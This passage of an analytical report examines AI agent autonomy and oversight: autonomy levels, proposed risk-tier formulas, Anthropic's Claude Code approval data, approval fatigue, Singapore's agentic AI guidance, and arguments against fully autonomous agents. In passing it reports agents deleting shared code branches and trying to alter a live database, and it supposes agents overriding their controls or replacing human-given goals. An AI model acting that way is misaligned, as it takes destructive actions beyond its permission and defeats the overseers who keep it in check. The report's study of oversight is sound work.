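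Dignity is a different reason for involving a person. A program has only the data it records about someone, and people may reasonably want to explain their lives to somebody who can understand them. The Polish questionnaire, for example, did not list homelessness or time in prison as possible causes of unemployment. Someone just out of prison could tell the clerk, but the clerk still had to choose another answer from the list. A defender of dignity could say that people are owed this conversation even if it never changed anyone's profile.

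Evidence that reviewers miss errors does not refute a claim about respect, so Green's criticism applies less directly here. It still applies if an agency uses the conversation to reassure people that someone has checked the result. Being heard is also worth much less if the listener cannot change the result.

These arguments can justify a duty to provide a human, even when the system would be more accurate without one, but not a lower risk class. A wrong refusal damages someone's income just as much when it follows a respectful conversation.

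## AI agents: approval, interruption and actions that cannot be undone

The officials in Spain and Poland had one score or profile to check for each case. An AI agent uses software tools to work towards a goal over many steps, and may take hundreds of actions before anyone looks at the result. For example, a shop owner might ask an agent to deal with late deliveries, and the agent might read the order records, email the customers and refund some of them. If the owner approves each refund but lets the agent send emails freely, no single level of autonomy describes the agent, because the human is in the loop for the refunds but out of the loop for the emails.

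The level also depends on the settings. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) describes a typical case in its guidance for companies, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, reads files without asking. It asks before editing a file, but that approval lasts for the whole session, and approval to run a command can be permanent. Users can choose looser settings for projects they consider low-risk. Two engineers using the same version may therefore have agents at different levels, and one click can change either agent's level.

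Researchers do not agree on which systems are agents. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that people use the word both for a program that calls a single tool and for one that pursues a long task independently. It also cites research in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over. A manual may describe a person as "on the loop", but someone who does not know when to take over has little real control.

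### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role the design leaves to the user. It illustrates all five levels with the same agent, tools and request for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy.

| Level | User's role | How they divide the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request. |
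| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent share the tasks. The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks for the user's preferences and expertise. The user can pause it and request changes. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything. The user can read its log and switch it off. |

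Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability, because the agent's abilities are the same at every level of autonomy. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. High autonomy also does not always mean high risk. A program that can only use a calculator might run unsupervised all day with almost no power to do harm.

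Level 4 does not fit the usual scale of human involvement because the human is in the loop for consequential actions and out of the loop for the rest. Oversight therefore depends heavily on whether the agent can tell which actions are consequential, which Feng and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult. Their definition of a "user" also includes other AI agents, so the approver at Level 4 need not be a person.

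One proposal is for an independent body to certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate with particular tools in a particular setting. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool. This maximum would be more useful to a regulator than a level that changes between sessions.

The proposed test for an agent's level is less convincing. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and the user then gives more and more help until it reaches a target success rate. An agent that succeeds alone is rated Level 5. But how much help an agent needs depends largely on its capability, so an agent whose developer makes it ask permission for everything could still be rated Level 5.

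### Two ways to turn autonomy into a risk tier

Two proposals from July 2026 assign an agent a risk tier based on its autonomy. They number their tiers in opposite directions, so "low", "medium" and "high" are clearer than the numbers.

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, rate an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. One is autonomy, which scores 1 if a person must approve every action, 2 if a person can intervene and 3 if nobody oversees the agent in real time. Others include the authority to act, access to other systems, the sensitivity of the data and whether anyone can undo the agent's actions. The assessor also picks one of Feng and colleagues' five levels. The rules are:

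- High risk if any dimension scores 3, or the agent is at Level 5.
- Medium risk if the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5.
- Low risk if every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.

Under these rules, the tier depends on the worst score. The average has no effect, because it can reach 1.5 only if at least one dimension scores 2 or more, which already rules out low risk. Liu and colleagues defend this emphasis because they do not want many harmless features to offset one dangerous one. This emphasis also makes the low tier very hard to reach. None of their seven example agents is in it, not even a tool that only suggests the next line of code.

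Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a "materiality score" for agents in financial institutions:

*R* = 0.6 × (*I* × *A*) + 0.4 × *T*

*I* is the severity of the worst harm the agent could do, from 1 to 10. *A* is the agent's autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). *T* is the total points for the agent's tools: 0.5 for each tool that reads internal data, 1 for each that reads external data, 2.5 for each that makes reversible changes and 5 for each that makes irreversible ones. *T* cannot exceed 20, so an agent with 60 harmless search tools does not look dangerous just because it has so many. A score of at least 28.5 means high risk, and one below 15.2 means low risk.

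Suppose a company's agent pays suppliers' invoices and has an impact of 9. Two of its tools read internal records, one looks up exchange rates, one drafts payments and one sends the money, so *T* is 1 + 1 + 2.5 + 5 = 9.5. The score is then 5.4 × *A* + 3.8. The last two columns show the agent's tier under each proposal if the company changes only the approval setting.

| Approval setting | *A* | *R* | Materiality tier | ARC tier |
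|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 1 | 9.2 | Low | High |
| Actions go ahead after a timeout unless a person intervenes | 2 | 14.6 | Low | High |
| A person reviews the logs daily | 3 | 20.0 | Medium | High |
| A person sees only exceptions | 4 | 25.4 | Medium | High |
| Nobody reviews individual actions | 5 | 30.8 | High | High |

On the materiality score, the approval setting alone can move the agent from the highest tier to the lowest. Under ARC the setting makes no difference, because the agent scores 3 for being able to execute transactions, 3 for reaching a bank's systems and 3 for making payments that are hard to undo.

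Both results are unsatisfactory. The materiality score puts the agent in the low tier even if payments go out automatically while the supervisor is at lunch. The agent could therefore launch after only a check on the pattern of its outputs, without the tests against malicious instructions that high-tier agents also need. ARC avoids this mistake but makes no allowance for a reviewer who catches most wrong payments.

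The materiality score also gives little weight to irreversibility. Adding another tool that makes irreversible changes would raise *R* by 2 points, while moving one step up the autonomy scale would raise it by 5.4. The score may count the approver twice, because the definition of the maximum impact score refers to an agent that acts without human confirmation. If the company lowered both *I* and *A* when it added an approver, the score would fall further than if it lowered *A* alone.

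Neither proposal has been validated against real harm. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated 17 invented agents. When the agent that executes trades failed a test, the system also blocked the six agents that depended on it, including a low-risk one that formats reports. The simulation is a useful check on how failures spread, and is similar in spirit to the EU's draft rule that linked systems be assessed as a whole. However, it does not show that high-scoring agents cause more harm.

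Liu and colleagues call their scores illustrative and acknowledge that assessors may disagree. Assessors could easily disagree about one of their examples, which describes agents that make purchases and payments. Liu and colleagues give these agents 1 for authority to act, which the framework defines as "read-only or advisory". Under the same definitions, executing transactions would score 3, which would raise the example from medium to high risk.

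### How often users approve and interrupt

The best data on what users do come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It analyses the use of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users can instead choose to have actions approved automatically.

| Users of Claude Code | Newer | More experienced |
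|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier.

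Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. This is plausible, but not every interruption corrects the agent. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, while 17% happened because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same shares apply to experienced users, they supply context or correct the agent in about 3% of turns. The figures do not measure how many mistakes these users miss or whether they intervene in time. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

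Claude Code stops to ask a question more often than users interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This could make supervision easier, since the user does not have to notice every problem alone, but Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may be stopping at the wrong moments.

Anthropic also examined about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). About 80% of all the actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67% of actions) than in the simplest ones (87%).

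A share of 0.8% still amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in a million. If these were spread evenly, an agent that took 200 actions would have an 80% chance of taking at least one irreversible action. But they are probably concentrated in certain jobs, so most agents would take none and a few would take many. The share also does not measure how much harm the actions could do, since a misdirected email and a deleted database each count once.

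The measurements have limits. Claude itself classified the actions, and when people checked a sample, they found it had sometimes labeled actions as involving a human when none was involved. Some of the riskiest actions were probably security tests, and Anthropic could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the results later. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test the work by running the code. Legal and medical work is harder to check, so supervision of agents there may be worse. The data end in early 2026, before the release of today's strongest models.

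### Why frequent requests can weaken review

Users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Its internal records include incidents in which one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository, and another tried to alter a live database.

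Most of the proposed actions may be harmless, so the 93% figure, like the low override rates in Spain and Poland, does not prove that reviewers are careless. But a long series of harmless requests can encourage the same complacency as in the Uber crash.

The user's time also limits how well approval works. If an agent asks for 200 approvals in a day and the user spends ten seconds on each, the reviews take 33 minutes, and ten seconds is rarely enough to understand a complicated command. If the agent asked only about the ten riskiest actions, the user could spend a minute on each and finish in ten minutes, but this works only if the dangerous actions are among the ten. Approving steps one at a time can also hide a bad plan, because each step may look reasonable on its own.

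Anthropic's data do not establish how much fatigue matters, because nobody in these studies planted dangerous requests and measured whether users caught fewer of them as the number of requests rose.

Anthropic argues that rules should not require a person to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It would rather ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. The company has a commercial interest in agents that need less attention, but the argument is sound for actions that people can undo. A programmer who notices a bad edit can restore the old file. But a supervisor who notices a mistaken bank transfer a minute later may be too late to reverse it, so approval beforehand is worth the delay.

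### Guidance from Singapore and the OECD

Singapore's guidance takes roughly this approach. The government announced the first version on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA revised the guidance in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

IMDA treats autonomy as a factor in how likely an error is and reversibility as a factor in how much harm the error does, but it gives no formula or tiers. Its autonomy factor mainly concerns how freely an agent can plan its work, so an agent that follows a fixed procedure counts as less risky even if nobody monitors it. IMDA covers human involvement separately, in four levels adapted from Feng and colleagues.

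The guidance recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as making payments or permanently deleting data, and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal. It also notes that an action may be hard to reverse for reasons outside the software. For example, an agent can cancel an order on a screen, but the company may already have a contract with the seller.

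IMDA suggests refusing the action by default if the human supervisor is unreachable, whereas under the timeout in the materiality score, a lack of response counts as approval. Refusal is usually safer for irreversible actions, but it could be harmful if the agent were trying to shut down a failing machine.

IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's actions, and how quickly they respond, to check that supervision still works. Neither figure measures how many errors they miss.

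One of IMDA's case studies reverses the usual order of classification. Dayos, an automation company, used an agent to replace its system for handling internal IT requests. Before launch, it rated each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The resulting tier determined how much autonomy the agent got:

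- Low severity, fully reversible (60% of requests, such as password resets): the agent acts once the person who made the request confirms, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks.
- Moderate severity, partly reversible (30%, such as repairing a failed connection between systems): the agent proposes a solution and an engineer must approve it.
- High severity, hard to reverse (10%, such as security changes): the agent does not handle these at all.

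This avoids the circularity in Canada's assessment, since adding an approver cannot lower the tier that made the approver necessary. The ratings can still be wrong. Dayos classes access requests as fully reversible, but a company that withdraws access from the wrong employee cannot make that person forget what they have read. A review every two weeks could come far too late. The case study describes a sensible design but gives no error rates, so it is not evidence that the design works.

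The OECD's work on agents is at an earlier stage. Its paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (February 2026) compares existing definitions but does not classify risk. An OECD summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, uses "AI agent" for a system that acts with some autonomy, and "agentic AI" generally for several agents that coordinate on complex goals over longer periods. The OECD suggests that later classifications could sort systems by autonomy, adaptiveness, area of use and scale of impact. This list omits reversibility, as did the autonomy criterion in the 2022 framework.

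Other rules may have larger gaps. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares eleven laws and policy documents, including the EU AI Act, and finds a recurring failure. It warns that such rules may protect the design decisions that determine whether an agent causes harm.

### Whether anyone should build fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) would go further than requiring approval for certain actions. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* argues that a system has more ways to harm people as they give up more control to it. An error early in a task can affect everything that follows, and an attacker who hijacks an agent can use all the access its owner has given it. An agent that can write and run any code might also override the controls meant to stop it. The researchers prefer semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control.

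Errors can accumulate as an agent takes more steps. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a mistake that goes uncorrected, the agent will complete 100 steps without one only 37% of the time. But the broader claim that risk rises with autonomy rests on a review of research and product descriptions, not on measurements of harm. Mitchell and colleagues also recognise that more autonomous agents can be more useful, for example to a blind person who needs help on a busy staircase.

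Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, give twelve arguments for a similar conclusion. One is that AI systems can inherit human prejudice and deceptiveness from their training data. They are most worried about a system that replaces the goal people gave it with one that threatens humanity. They reject any time limit on their position, because they think some of these arguments will remain valid however much the technology improves.

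These papers oppose slightly different things. Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined limits. For Adewumi and colleagues, it can set its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. On Feng and colleagues' scale, it only has to work with no user involvement except an off-switch. The unsupervised calculator would be fully autonomous only by the last definition, and there is no obvious reason to ban it.

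Feng and colleagues think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, with two possible exceptions. One is a closed environment, such as a simulation, where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world. The other is work so complex that human intervention is likely to make the result worse. The experiments on people working with AI make this second exception credible, and Waymo's record suggests that some systems can work safely without a supervisor. But Waymo's record covers millions of miles of a single task, and there is no comparable record for an agent that can use any program on a computer.

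The case for autonomous weapons is more contentious. Adewumi and colleagues cite Riesen (2022), who defends fully autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war. They object that Riesen does not explain whose laws would apply or how anyone could verify that a weapon obeys them. Verification is the harder problem, because death is irreversible and tests cannot reproduce every situation in a war.

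A ban on full autonomy would also leave open how much a person has to do for an agent to count as semi-autonomous. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous is about as risky as one that needs none. A developer could comply with the ban by adding an "approve" button, and a user who clicked it without reading would give the agent nearly all the autonomy the ban was meant to prevent.
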